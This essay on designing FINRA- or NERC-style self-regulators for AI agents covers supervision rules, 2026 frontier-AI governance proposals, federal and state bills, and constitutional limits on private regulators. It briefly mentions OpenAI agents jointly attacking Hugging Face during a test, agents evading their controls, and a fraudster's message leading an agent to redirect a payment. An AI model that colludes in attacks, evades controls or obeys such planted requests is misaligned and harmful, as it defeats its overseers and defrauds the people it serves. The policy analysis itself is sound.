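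In an assessment published in November 2026, METR estimated from internal Anthropic data that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. If that cut the doubling time to two months, task length would grow 16-fold during a single SEC review.

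The reasoning test is ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

None of these figures directly measures how hard an agent is to supervise. Longer tasks mean more actions between human decisions, but a person can still refuse a payment to a changed bank account, no matter how capable the requesting agent is.

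### Are self-regulators faster than government agencies?

Supporters of an SRO for AI often say it would move faster than the government. *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article by Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy, argues that AI capabilities can change faster than conventional federal rulemaking, and that an industry-funded body could hire experts on market terms and keep its tests up to date.

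The record doesn't show that self-regulators adopt binding rules much faster than government agencies. After the 2021 storm, the Public Utility Commission of Texas, a state agency, adopted a winter protection rule in October and required plants to comply by December. NERC's first mandatory rules took effect 16 months later, although NERC had started work before the storm. But the Texas commission was acting under a new state law and pressure from an angry public, and Texas had gone without mandatory winter protection for the ten years after 2011.

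Trading software offers another comparison. The SEC proposed its market access rule in January 2010, and brokers had to start complying 18 months later, in July 2011. FINRA's rule on algorithm developers took four months longer. The extra time isn't surprising, because a FINRA rule can go through two rounds of public comment, one at FINRA and one at the SEC.

Some government rules take far longer. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 16 federal rules and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly fourteen. NERC's average of just over three years is only slightly shorter, and neither figure comes from a random sample of comparable rules.

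The Cato Institute explains that an SRO's speed advantage may be small because an SRO that can shut a company out of its market needs close government supervision. That supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. An SRO may still be quicker at work that doesn't bind anyone, such as guidance and new tests.

### Ways to make rules faster

A broad duty lets a regulator act before it has written a specific rule. FINRA's Rule 3110 covered AI agents as soon as the first broker used one, and FINRA's annual reports then added advice on agents two years in a row. Formal guidance has been slower, and FINRA was still gathering views on how its rules apply to AI tools after a roundtable in September 2026. Guidance without a duty behind it isn't binding. For example, a plant owner who ignored the 2011 advice on cold weather broke no rule.

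Regulators can move quickly in an emergency. Five weeks after the flash crash of May 2010, the SEC approved rules from the exchanges and FINRA that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. The exchanges and FINRA extended these "circuit breakers" beyond their six-month trial and later replaced them with bands that stop trades too far from the recent price. On 24 August 2015 the new system paused trading nearly 1,300 times, which was far too often, and the exchanges and FINRA adjusted it. It became permanent in 2019.

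The circuit breakers were introduced quickly partly because the SEC wanted them and exchanges could already halt trading. The Consolidated Audit Trail, a response to the same crash, required a huge new database and took until 2024. A rule that makes companies use a stop button they already have is more like the circuit breakers than one that makes them build new monitoring software.

FINRA can also put some routine rule changes into effect as soon as it files them, and the SEC then has 60 days to decide whether to suspend them. In September 2026 FINRA used this route to pause a trading fee from the start of October. It also used it to change its procedure for expelling firms, after a court had objected to the old one (SEC, 2025). The law allows this route only in limited circumstances, so a costly new duty to supervise agents probably wouldn't qualify.

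Expiry dates can make a rule written quickly less risky, because a bad one ends unless somebody renews it. In practice they lead to reviews more often than to repeal. The trial of trading bands became permanent, and FINRA decided to make its trial of remote inspections permanent too. Hoefer suggests that any compulsory SRO for AI should expire after five years unless Congress renews it. Five years may be a sensible interval for reviewing whether the body should exist, but it is much too long to wait before checking a number in one of its rules.

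Deadlines seem to have helped NERC more than its own procedural reforms did. In October 2023 FERC ordered standards for solar farms, wind farms and batteries, and set a series of deadlines. NERC made its second filing on 4 November 2025, and FERC issued its *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) by late February. The deadlines also forced a decision when the voters couldn't agree. NERC's trustees have a special power to complete a standard that FERC has ordered. According to NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025), they had never used it before 2024, when they used it twice, once for solar and similar plants and once for cold weather.

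If NERC misses a deadline for a standard, FERC can't write the standard itself. Congress could let the agency supervising an AI self-regulator do so, which would remove the members' reason to stall. Neither FINRA nor NERC works under exactly that arrangement, so there is no record of how often the agency would have to use this power.

NERC's newest project concerns the AI industry's data centres, which can destabilize the grid when many of their computers disconnect at once. NERC began with a draft of voluntary guidance in November 2025, which drew more than 800 comments (NERC, 2026). It authorized work on mandatory standards in March 2026. In July, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file the standards by the end of the year, because FERC wanted more certainty than "voluntary timelines" could provide.

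Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the standards had passed their final vote by mid-October. They would cover sites that draw at least 50 megawatts from high-voltage lines. NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

The process took about eight months from authorization to filing, compared with a decade for the cold-weather rules. FERC's order can't fully explain the difference, because NERC had already set itself the same deadline. It probably also helped that most of the voters were power companies, while most of the cost would fall on data centres. AI developers might be just as quick to pass rules for businesses that use agents, but take much longer to pass rules for themselves.

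Technical staff can also update a test without changing the rule that requires it. FINRA's staff replace exam questions this way. This keeps the exam usable but doesn't show that the questions test the right skills. The current cold-weather standard also lets one of its own limits change without another vote. It requires plant owners to calculate an extreme temperature from local weather records since 2000 and to recalculate it at least every five years. A self-regulator could likewise set the pass mark for planted errors from the recent scores of the best reviewers.

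### Which parts of a supervision rule go out of date?

The SEC's market access rule of 2010 still covers AI agents because it limits the orders a broker may send, whatever software produces them. Some requirements in the draft rule for AI agents likewise apply regardless of how the agent works, while others depend on it.

| Part of the draft | How fast it ages | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A named person who may stop the agent | Slowly | It depends on the company, not the model |
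| A list of permitted actions, with a block on the rest | Slowly | The company changes the list, not the rule |
| The kinds of action that need approval | Moderately | Agents acquire new ways to do harm |
| No more than 50 decisions a day per reviewer | Moderately | People's attention stays the same, but the decisions get more complicated |
| A halt within 60 seconds | Quickly | A faster agent does more in a minute |
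| Planted errors and their pass mark | Quickly | Agents start to make different mistakes |

Better drafting would keep some of the rules from going out of date so quickly. The stopping rule could forbid the agent to begin any new action after the stop command, instead of allowing it a minute. The draft requires a stop test every three months. It could also require one whenever the model changes, since a supplier may update the model several times between the scheduled tests.

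Even a well-drafted list of actions that require approval will need additions. For example, the draft doesn't mention agents that start other agents or pass work to them. That omission would have seemed minor before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together in July 2026.

A self-regulator could put the lasting duties in the rule itself and keep the numbers, tests and list of risky actions in a schedule that its staff can change. A stricter number could take effect at once and lapse after six months unless the supervising agency approved it. Staff would sometimes need to relax a requirement, for example if software became much better than people at checking a certain kind of action. Those changes should wait for the agency's approval, because each one would save money for the companies that pay the staff's salaries.

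## Should one body cover all AI agents, or one for each industry?

FINRA's rules apply to an AI agent only when a broker uses it, and NERC's only when it helps run the high-voltage grid. A wholesaler's agent comes under neither. Congress could create one self-regulator for every company that uses AI agents, or a separate one for each industry. Most of the proposals made in 2026 would instead regulate the companies that develop the most capable models, known as frontier models, and largely leave out the companies that use agents.

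### The proposals of 2026

On 29 April Thomas proposed that Congress require AI developers above certain thresholds for measures such as computing power and revenue to join an SRO. The Frontier Model Forum, to which most leading developers already belong, would serve as the SRO under a new supervising agency, and its members would pay for it. The SRO could fine a developer, suspend a model or, in extreme cases, bar the developer from operating. In Thomas's example, a developer whose model scores above a set level on a test of biological risk would have to submit the results of further safety tests before releasing it.

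In June Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed the same structure and called it a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Any company that had developed a frontier model would join. At first, outside auditors would check once a year whether each company had followed its own published safety framework, and report confidentially to the FARO. Audits against common standards would come later. Google listed the American Medical Association among the precedents, although American doctors can practise without joining it.

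Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. Developers would voluntarily submit models to a standards body for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry if the dangers grew, a power that Axios emphasized in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). According to Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the plan, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wanted a clear timetable for making it compulsory.

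Days later, news emerged of a plan for an independent regulator reporting to the SEC, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. AI companies had been complaining about improvised government decisions, such as the export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily in June. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the plan would give both Silicon Valley and Wall Street a larger role in setting safety standards. Companies that use AI would therefore help to write the rules. The article doesn't say whether the rules would bind those companies, who would pay, what the tests would cover or what the SEC would do.

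On 30 July Thomas published a revised design. Membership would extend to any company with a model that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, a threshold only a handful of models then met. A charge on companies that provide computing power would replace members' fees, partly to stop any one developer from using its contribution as leverage. Thomas also dropped the idea of a wholly new agency, which could take years to set up. The supervisor would instead grow out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department that tests AI models. If the SRO didn't respond adequately to a request for a rule, the supervisor could impose its own.

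Meanwhile the White House was circulating a draft executive order to create an SRO for companies that make state-of-the-art models, but the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on a Chinese financial news site, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reports that Zuckerberg also advised President Trump against such a body. Zuckerberg and Huang later signed the September accord.

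Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead without the government and planned their own body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The working group hadn't decided who would belong or whether the Authority would run tests itself. Meta and many developers of freely available models were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations.

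News reports up to early December 2026 gave no sign that the Authority had launched. Its auditors' certificates may come too late for the first audits, because the six companies in the September accord have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Proposal | Members | Funding | Main powers | Supervising agency | Subject |
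|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised SRO, first version (April) | Large AI developers | Members' fees | Binding rules, fines, suspension of models | A new agency | Catastrophic risks |
| FARO (June) | Developers of frontier models | Industry | Standards, yearly audits, checks before release | Commerce, Treasury or Energy | Cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks |
| Standards body (14 July) | Developers whose models pass set benchmarks | Mostly industry | Voluntary tests, later a condition of release | Federal, not named | Cyber, biological and other high risks, including deception |
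| Treasury-backed plan (July) | Not public | Undecided | Vetting of models | SEC | Safety of leading models |
| Supervised SRO, revised (30 July) | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations | Charge on computing providers | As in April, plus audits of development and internal use | An agency built from CAISI | Catastrophic risks |
| Draft executive order (stalled) | Makers of state-of-the-art models | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
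| Standards Authority (planned) | Undecided | Not public | Standards and certificates; enforcement not settled | None | Testing, incident reports, auditors |

The Standards Authority would not be an SRO as defined here, because no agency would approve its rules or act if it failed to enforce them. It would be more like Responsible Care after the chemical industry added outside auditors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them.

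### Testing a model and supervising an agent

The published proposals would mainly test models and audit developers. The body Hassabis proposes would test models for signs of deception and attempts to bypass safety guardrails, and Thomas's SRO would audit how developers monitor their models after release. This would make agents easier to supervise, since nobody can reliably supervise an agent that evades its controls. But a wholesaler could still deploy a model that passed every test and let it pay any account without approval.

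Google argues in its paper that the federal government doesn't need new regulatory regimes for everyday uses of AI where they would duplicate existing law, and can adapt current laws to deal with specific harms. That is sensible where existing law works. Stealing a supplier's payment is already a crime, for example, but the law against theft applies after the money has gone, and a supervision rule should stop the payment. Google does call for meaningful human oversight of critical employment decisions, but doesn't give that job to the FARO. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that the company is helping to define what counts as an AI problem.

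Google's distinction is also hard to apply to agents. The wholesaler's use of AI is ordinary, but its agent may well run on a frontier model. The FARO would check whether the model can help with a cyberattack, but nobody would check whether the accounts manager can stop the agent.

Thomas's July plan reaches some deployers. Companies could offer a foreign model only if the SRO had certified it. They could use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, only if it was on a register of cleared models and they declared under penalty that they hadn't weakened its safeguards. These rules limit which models a company may use but don't require anyone at the company to monitor them.

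There is a good argument for starting with developers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in one of OpenAI's own tests, and Thomas's SRO would cover models that developers use only internally. It is also much easier to examine about a dozen developers than all their customers. An SRO for developers could require them to support the stop controls and logs that every deployer needs.

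But it couldn't put a named employee on duty at the wholesaler's or check the agent after every change the wholesaler makes. Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that a certificate based on one moment fails for systems that change between measurements. A deployer changes an agent whenever it adds a tool or gives new instructions, and the developer may never hear of the change.

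### One agent in three companies

Suppose a software company builds a customer-service agent on a frontier model and sells it to a broker, an electric utility and an online shop. A fraudster posing as a customer sends each company's agent the same message, claiming to have changed banks and asking for the money she is owed to be sent to a new account. The broker owes the real customer the proceeds of a share sale, the utility owes her a refund on her bill, and the shop owes her the price of a coat she returned.

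The broker is a member of FINRA, so it must meet Rule 3110's requirements on account changes and payments. If it has no procedures for meeting them, FINRA can fine it even if the fraud fails.

NERC's standards bind the utility, but they cover grid operation, not refunds. The state commission that regulates the utility's dealings with customers could act on a complaint. If the utility used a similar agent to help switch power lines, NERC's rules on monitoring and certified operators would apply. A self-regulator for the power industry therefore covers only part of what a power company does, and an AI agent may well work outside that part.

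The online shop has no self-regulator. The card network's contract applies if the shop refunds the customer's card, but it doesn't cover a transfer to a bank account. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces general consumer law, could act if the shop were careless enough, but it would probably learn of the problem only after many customers had lost money.

Neither the software company nor its customers would belong to any of the self-regulators proposed for frontier developers, unless one of them also trained a frontier model. The laboratory that built the model would be a member, but it might have followed all the rules.

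| Where the agent works | With today's industry bodies | With one body for all agents |
|---|---|---|
| Broker, paying out a customer's money | FINRA's rules on account changes and payments | FINRA's rules and the new body's |
| Utility, refunding a bill | No SRO rule | The new body's rule |
| Utility, helping to run the grid | NERC's standards | NERC's standards and the new body's |
| Online shop, refunding a coat | No SRO rule | The new body's rule |

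If the new body adopted the draft rule on approvals, all three companies would have to hold the payment until a named employee approved it. The shop and the utility's billing department have no such rule now, but the broker already has one and would then have to follow two.

### Expertise, overlap and scarce staff

An industry body can recognize its industry's mistakes. FINRA's examiners can spot a misleading promise about returns, and NERC's auditors know which switch should never open while another is closed. A general AI body would know more about how agents evade a block or lose track of a task. Examining a broker's AI agent properly requires both kinds of knowledge, so either body would have to hire or borrow people with the expertise it lacks.

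Relying on industry bodies would work least well in industries that don't have one, and most companies that might use an agent are in such industries. Congress has set up or recognized these bodies in securities, futures, the power grid and horse racing. Each new one would need its own law, and probably a political fight to pass it. The rules of NERC, the power grid's body, became binding only after the 2003 blackout. Smaller failures, such as agents sometimes paying the wrong invoice, are unlikely to make wholesalers campaign for a regulator.

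A single body would cover more companies than it could examine. The United States has about six million companies with employees. If one in twenty used agents for risky actions, the body would have 300,000 members, roughly ninety times as many as FINRA. If each examiner could handle 50 companies a year, examining every member once every three years would take 2,000 examiners, and members would have to help pay for them.

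Such a large membership would also be hard to govern. If every company had one vote, 300,000 deployers could outvote a dozen developers and make them responsible for everything, even the number of payments a manager approves in a day. If votes depended on size, the developers might put nearly all the duties on their customers, much as NERC's voters were quick to pass rules for data centres. Requiring a majority in separate chambers of developers and deployers would limit how far either group could shift duties to the other, but it would slow rulemaking.

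Inconsistent rules are expensive for companies that sell agents to many industries. If ten industry bodies each wrote their own log format, the software company would have to build and maintain ten. Inconsistent rules would also cause trouble for a company that works in several industries. If a retailer also lends money and delivers parcels, and uses the same agent for all three, its reviewers could face three different daily limits on how many decisions they may make.

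A single body would add duties for companies that already have a self-regulator. Two sets of examiners would ask a broker for the same logs, and both bodies might fine it for the same missed approval. The SEC reduces similar duplication by letting self-regulators that share members divide the work of examining them, so a broker that belongs to FINRA and several exchanges doesn't need a full examination by each. An AI body could likewise accept FINRA's examination wherever FINRA's rule was at least as strict as its own.

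The shortage of technical staff is a reason to have fewer bodies. Thomas puts the pay of a highly skilled AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. If ten industry bodies each needed five such engineers, the engineers would cost $50 million a year in total and might be hard to find at any salary. A shared team of 20 would cost $20 million and could include specialists that a team of five couldn't. The Council on Foreign Relations article describes people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way as the scarcest resource, and notes that they increasingly work in the private sector.

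Government offices have trouble keeping both leaders and engineers. CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, and Kahn reports that the administration had replaced its original choice because he once worked for Anthropic. An industry-funded body could pay more, though it would still have to decide whether recent employees of the leading developers were too close to them. Most examinations of deployers wouldn't need such people, because an ordinary examiner can ask who was on duty and time how long a stop button takes to work. The body would need its most expensive staff mainly to design the tests.

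### A common core with industry additions

Some parts of the draft supervision rule could be the same for every company because they depend little on what the company sells. These are the requirements for a responsible person, a block on actions outside the permitted list, a stop test, an incident report and a log. One central body could write them and design the tests.

Industry bodies would then decide which actions need approval and how much work a reviewer can handle. FINRA might require approval before an agent recommends a complex investment, and NERC might require it before an agent disconnects a power line. A reviewer who checks coat refunds can reasonably decide more cases in a day than one who checks trades worth millions. The industry bodies could add to the core rules but not remove any, because companies would otherwise have a reason to lobby them for exemptions.

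The payment card industry already divides work in a similar way between its standards council and the card networks, without a separate regulator for each kind of shop.

The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests separating the work further by using money from outside the industry to pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", so that AI companies don't fund the process that sets their own standards. The companies could still pay for testing equipment that all evaluators share. In the mixed design, FINRA and NERC could then use the same simulated invoices or frozen displays instead of each building its own. The weak point is securing the outside money, since Congress might cut it just when a standard became inconvenient.

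Someone would still have to enforce the rules on companies like the online shop. The developers' SRO could reach many of them through contracts, much as Visa reaches merchants through their banks. It could bar its members from supplying a model for agents unless the customer accepted the common core. The laboratory would put this condition in its contract with the software company, which would put it in its contract with the shop. If the shop broke the rule, the SRO could fine the laboratory, which could recover the money from the software company, which could in turn recover it from the shop.

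This would bind far more companies than the SRO had members. It would rely on developers' control over access to their models, as comics wholesalers once used their control over distribution. A developer might hesitate to cut off a large customer, but the fine would give it a reason to, and its rivals would be under the same rule. It would still not reach companies that run open-weight models on their own computers, and it would give developers a reason to collect more information about their customers' businesses than many customers would like.

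If Congress chose this design, it could begin with the largest software companies that sell agents. Examiners could test whether each product pauses, stops and keeps a proper log, and one examination would benefit all of that product's customers. Examiners could then check whether customers' employees actually read the agents' requests, starting with a random sample. The sample would also show how well the contracts were working, which reports from the software companies alone could not.

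### Regulators that compete

Companies could instead choose their regulator. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one licensed regulator but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper or better methods, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve those outcomes.

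For human supervision, the outcome might be the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. One private regulator might raise that share by shortening shifts, and another by using software to remove the easy cases. The government wouldn't have to know in advance which worked better. A regulator that specialized in small shops could also develop cheaper tests than a national body designed around banks.

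Companies might choose the most lenient regulator. Suppose a private regulator has 100 clients, each paying $20,000 a year. By being more lenient, it could attract another 50 and earn an extra $1 million a year. If its licence is worth $10 million in future profits, leniency is profitable whenever the yearly chance of losing the licence is below 10%. The regulators would then have the same five-firm problem.

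The Council on Foreign Relations article makes a related comparison with credit-rating agencies, which collected fees from the companies they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's members also fund it, but a broker can't threaten to move to a competing regulator.

Thomas objects that government experts would have to run their own tests to check private auditors' results, duplicating the auditors' work. He thinks an SRO could do the audits itself or set rules about process that are easier to verify. His objection is less serious for audits of supervision than for audits of dangerous capabilities, because government examiners could check supervision by planting errors at a few of each auditor's clients. If an auditor reported that reviewers caught 80% of errors and the examiners found that they caught only 40%, the examiners would know where to look without repeating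 the whole audit.

A related "private governance" proposal would give companies some protection from lawsuits if they joined a certified private body. If one member's safety failure caused the body to lose its certificate, every member would lose the protection, so members would have a reason to watch one another. Thomas doubts that this would work in bodies with only a few members, where losing the certificate would do less harm. It might also work badly in very large bodies, because no company can watch 50,000 others.

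California's SB 813, a bill still pending in April 2026, had some of the same features. A state commission would license "independent verification organizations", which could grant legal benefits to AI companies that passed their checks. Thomas argues that the bill couldn't stop competition from weakening safety, since developers needn't take part. He also objects that it gave AI companies no direct role in setting standards, though people who worry about industry influence may consider that an advantage. Protection from lawsuits might be worth more to a small shop than to a developer, but only if the shop expected to be sued.

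### Federal bills and state laws

Congress could also have the government set the standards itself. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three bills before Congress in December would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models and the power to block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent verification organizations to evaluate the models, which is a version of SB 813's idea.

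The third, a bipartisan draft called the SAFE AI Act, comes closest to a rule on human supervision. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI require those companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". By specifying the levels, CAISI could turn "meaningful human oversight", which is too vague for an examiner to check, into a checkable requirement. Hashim and colleagues interpret this provision as a way to prevent fully automated AI research. However, the bill would apply to developers of frontier models, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

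Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework in October that also relies on government standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write them, government and outside testers would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) contrasts this with the voluntary standards that the White House and some Republicans prefer. The framework's section on AI in "consequential decisions" might cover some deployers, but the framework contains no legislative text and leaves penalties undecided.

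States have moved faster. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi expects how California carries out its law to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

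Separate rule-makers can produce inconsistent rules, as the two deadlines for reporting incidents show on a small scale. A developer can meet both by reporting within 72 hours, so this difference causes little trouble. It would be harder to satisfy two states that required incompatible log formats. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* asked in June for a federal framework built on the three state laws, an approach that the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls "reverse federalism". Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, also wants a federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. None of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws.

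None of these federal bills or state laws would require the online shop to have an employee approve the refund to a new account. A legislature could require this without waiting for a self-regulator. It could write the common core into law, let FINRA and NERC enforce it on the companies they already examine, and have an agency such as the FTC enforce it on the rest. The agency would visit very few shops, so it would need the right to demand shops' logs and large penalties for those it caught breaking the law.

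## Would a self-regulator for AI be lawful and independent of the industry?

Congress can write rules for AI agents itself or have an agency write them. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body, such as one run by AI companies, may help to regulate only if a public authority keeps the final say. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) gives two reasons for this limit. The Constitution gives federal power to the government alone, and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process protects a company from rules that its competitors impose on it.

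A self-regulator could satisfy the courts and still serve its largest members. Its independence depends more on who sits on its board, who pays for it and who has to join than on whether it is lawful.

### Coal prices and telephone charges

In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that based wages and hours for coal miners on agreements between the largest coal producers and the mine workers. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the companies making the rules might want to harm the smaller ones that had to follow them.

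Congress then changed the law so that boards of coal producers could only propose minimum prices and other rules, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940).

The Court applied the same test in 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. A private company estimates the figures that determine how much telephone companies must pay into a fund for affordable service. The challengers complained that the Federal Communications Commission rubber-stamped those estimates. The Court found it sufficient that the estimates couldn't take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". That test is easy to meet, but the company was only doing arithmetic, while a body that decides how many payments a manager may approve in a day would be making policy.

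### FINRA and horseracing

Courts have used the doctrine against two SROs since 2016, when *Double Deference in Administrative Law* described it as no real check on them.

FINRA fined the broker Alpine Securities $2.3 million in 2022 and ordered its expulsion for allegedly charging customers unreasonable fees, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. Alpine sued, and FINRA later tried to expel it through a faster procedure. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the firm had a chance to get a full SEC review (Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling*). The ruling was preliminary, and the judges split two to one on FINRA's wider authority, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024).

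The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's case against FINRA in June 2025. Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) suggests the justices may have thought the case was at too early a stage. In April 2026 a district judge dismissed the rest of Alpine's complaint, and Alpine plans to appeal. One of its claims, that firms facing FINRA penalties are entitled to a jury, must go directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). If that claim succeeded, an AI self-regulator might have to go to court to impose its larger fines.

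A 2020 law lets a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce rules on doping and racetrack safety under the FTC's oversight. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the law down because the FTC couldn't reject rules over policy disagreements. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, for example, the FTC told them that it had no power to question the policy. Congress then let the FTC change the authority's rules, as the SEC can change FINRA's. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits now both accept the way the authority makes rules.

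They disagree about enforcement. Writing for the Fifth Circuit in June, Duncan (2026) ruled in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that the authority's enforcement powers are unconstitutional. The authority can investigate people, search their premises, fine them and sue them without the FTC's permission. Its penalties take effect at once unless the FTC or an FTC judge suspends them. One veterinarian left two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer, and the authority fined him $5,000 and banned him for 14 months. The FTC can reverse a penalty, but by then the authority has already carried out the search and imposed the fine. Duncan compares the authority to a club of car enthusiasts that stops and tickets speeding drivers, with the mayor reviewing the fines.

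The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same powers in December 2025, reasoning that the FTC can review any penalty from scratch and can rewrite the rules on how the authority investigates. *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) defends this view for the US government and gives the example of a jockey who whips a horse too often. The authority penalizes him after watching a video of the race, and an FTC official can watch the same video and decide again.

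An AI agent's log is like that video, because an agency could read it again and reach its own decision. An examiner's unannounced visit to a wholesaler's office is more like the search of the trailer, which no later review can undo.

Reviews have also been rare. In 2024 Texas counted more than 2,000 rulings on racetrack safety and 375 actions on doping, but only 13 cases in which an FTC judge had reviewed a penalty, according to SCOTUSblog. Most people may have accepted their penalties, or an appeal may have cost more than the fine. Both sides have asked the Supreme Court to settle the disagreement, and their petitions were still pending on 8 September 2026.

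| Decision | What it would mean for an AI body |
|---|---|
| *Carter Coal* (1936) | The largest developers couldn't agree on rules that bind everyone else |
| *Sunshine Anthracite* (1940) | They could propose rules to an agency that can approve, reject or change them |
| *Consumers' Research* (2025) | The agency could approve proposals quickly, but none could take effect without it |
| *Alpine v. FINRA* (2024) | The body couldn't shut a company out of the market before the agency's review |
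| Sixth Circuit on horseracing (2025) | Later review of penalties, plus power over the enforcement rules, would survive a general challenge |
| Fifth Circuit on horseracing (2026) | The agency would also need control over investigations, fines and lawsuits |

Congress could design an AI body to pass the Fifth Circuit's test without waiting for the Supreme Court. Duncan listed powers that the SEC has over FINRA and the FTC lacks over the horseracing authority. The SEC can enforce the law itself, end FINRA's role as a regulator and remove its board members for cause. Only the SEC can sue in federal court. But the Fifth Circuit said it wasn't deciding whether FINRA's arrangement is constitutional, so copying it would not guarantee success.

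These rulings also create a problem for letting a self-regulator's staff tighten a numerical limit immediately and get the agency's approval later. A new limit on reviewers' workload, for example, would bind companies before the agency had agreed to it. The agency could instead approve a range in advance, such as 20 to 50 decisions a day, and let the staff set the limit within that range.

### Private body or part of the government?

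*One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) argues that a FINRA for AI would be unlawful because FINRA itself is unlawful. Morgan writes for the Washington Legal Foundation, which has argued in court that FINRA violates the Constitution's Appointments Clause. Under that clause, the president must normally appoint people who exercise significant federal authority, with the Senate's consent, and FINRA's examiners and rule-writers are not appointed this way.

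The district judge rejected this argument in Alpine's case because she considered FINRA a private entity (AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*). But giving the government enough control over a private body to satisfy the nondelegation doctrine may make that body part of the government, and so subject to the Appointments Clause. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that Amtrak, the passenger railway, was part of the government for free-speech purposes because Congress had created it to serve public goals and the government had permanent power to appoint most of its directors.

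An agency supervising an AI body should therefore control what the body does without choosing most of its board. Thomas proposes something close to this, in which the agency could veto board candidates but wouldn't pick them. That may not be enough, because in a later Amtrak case the Court also considered the government's control over the railway's budget and daily operations.

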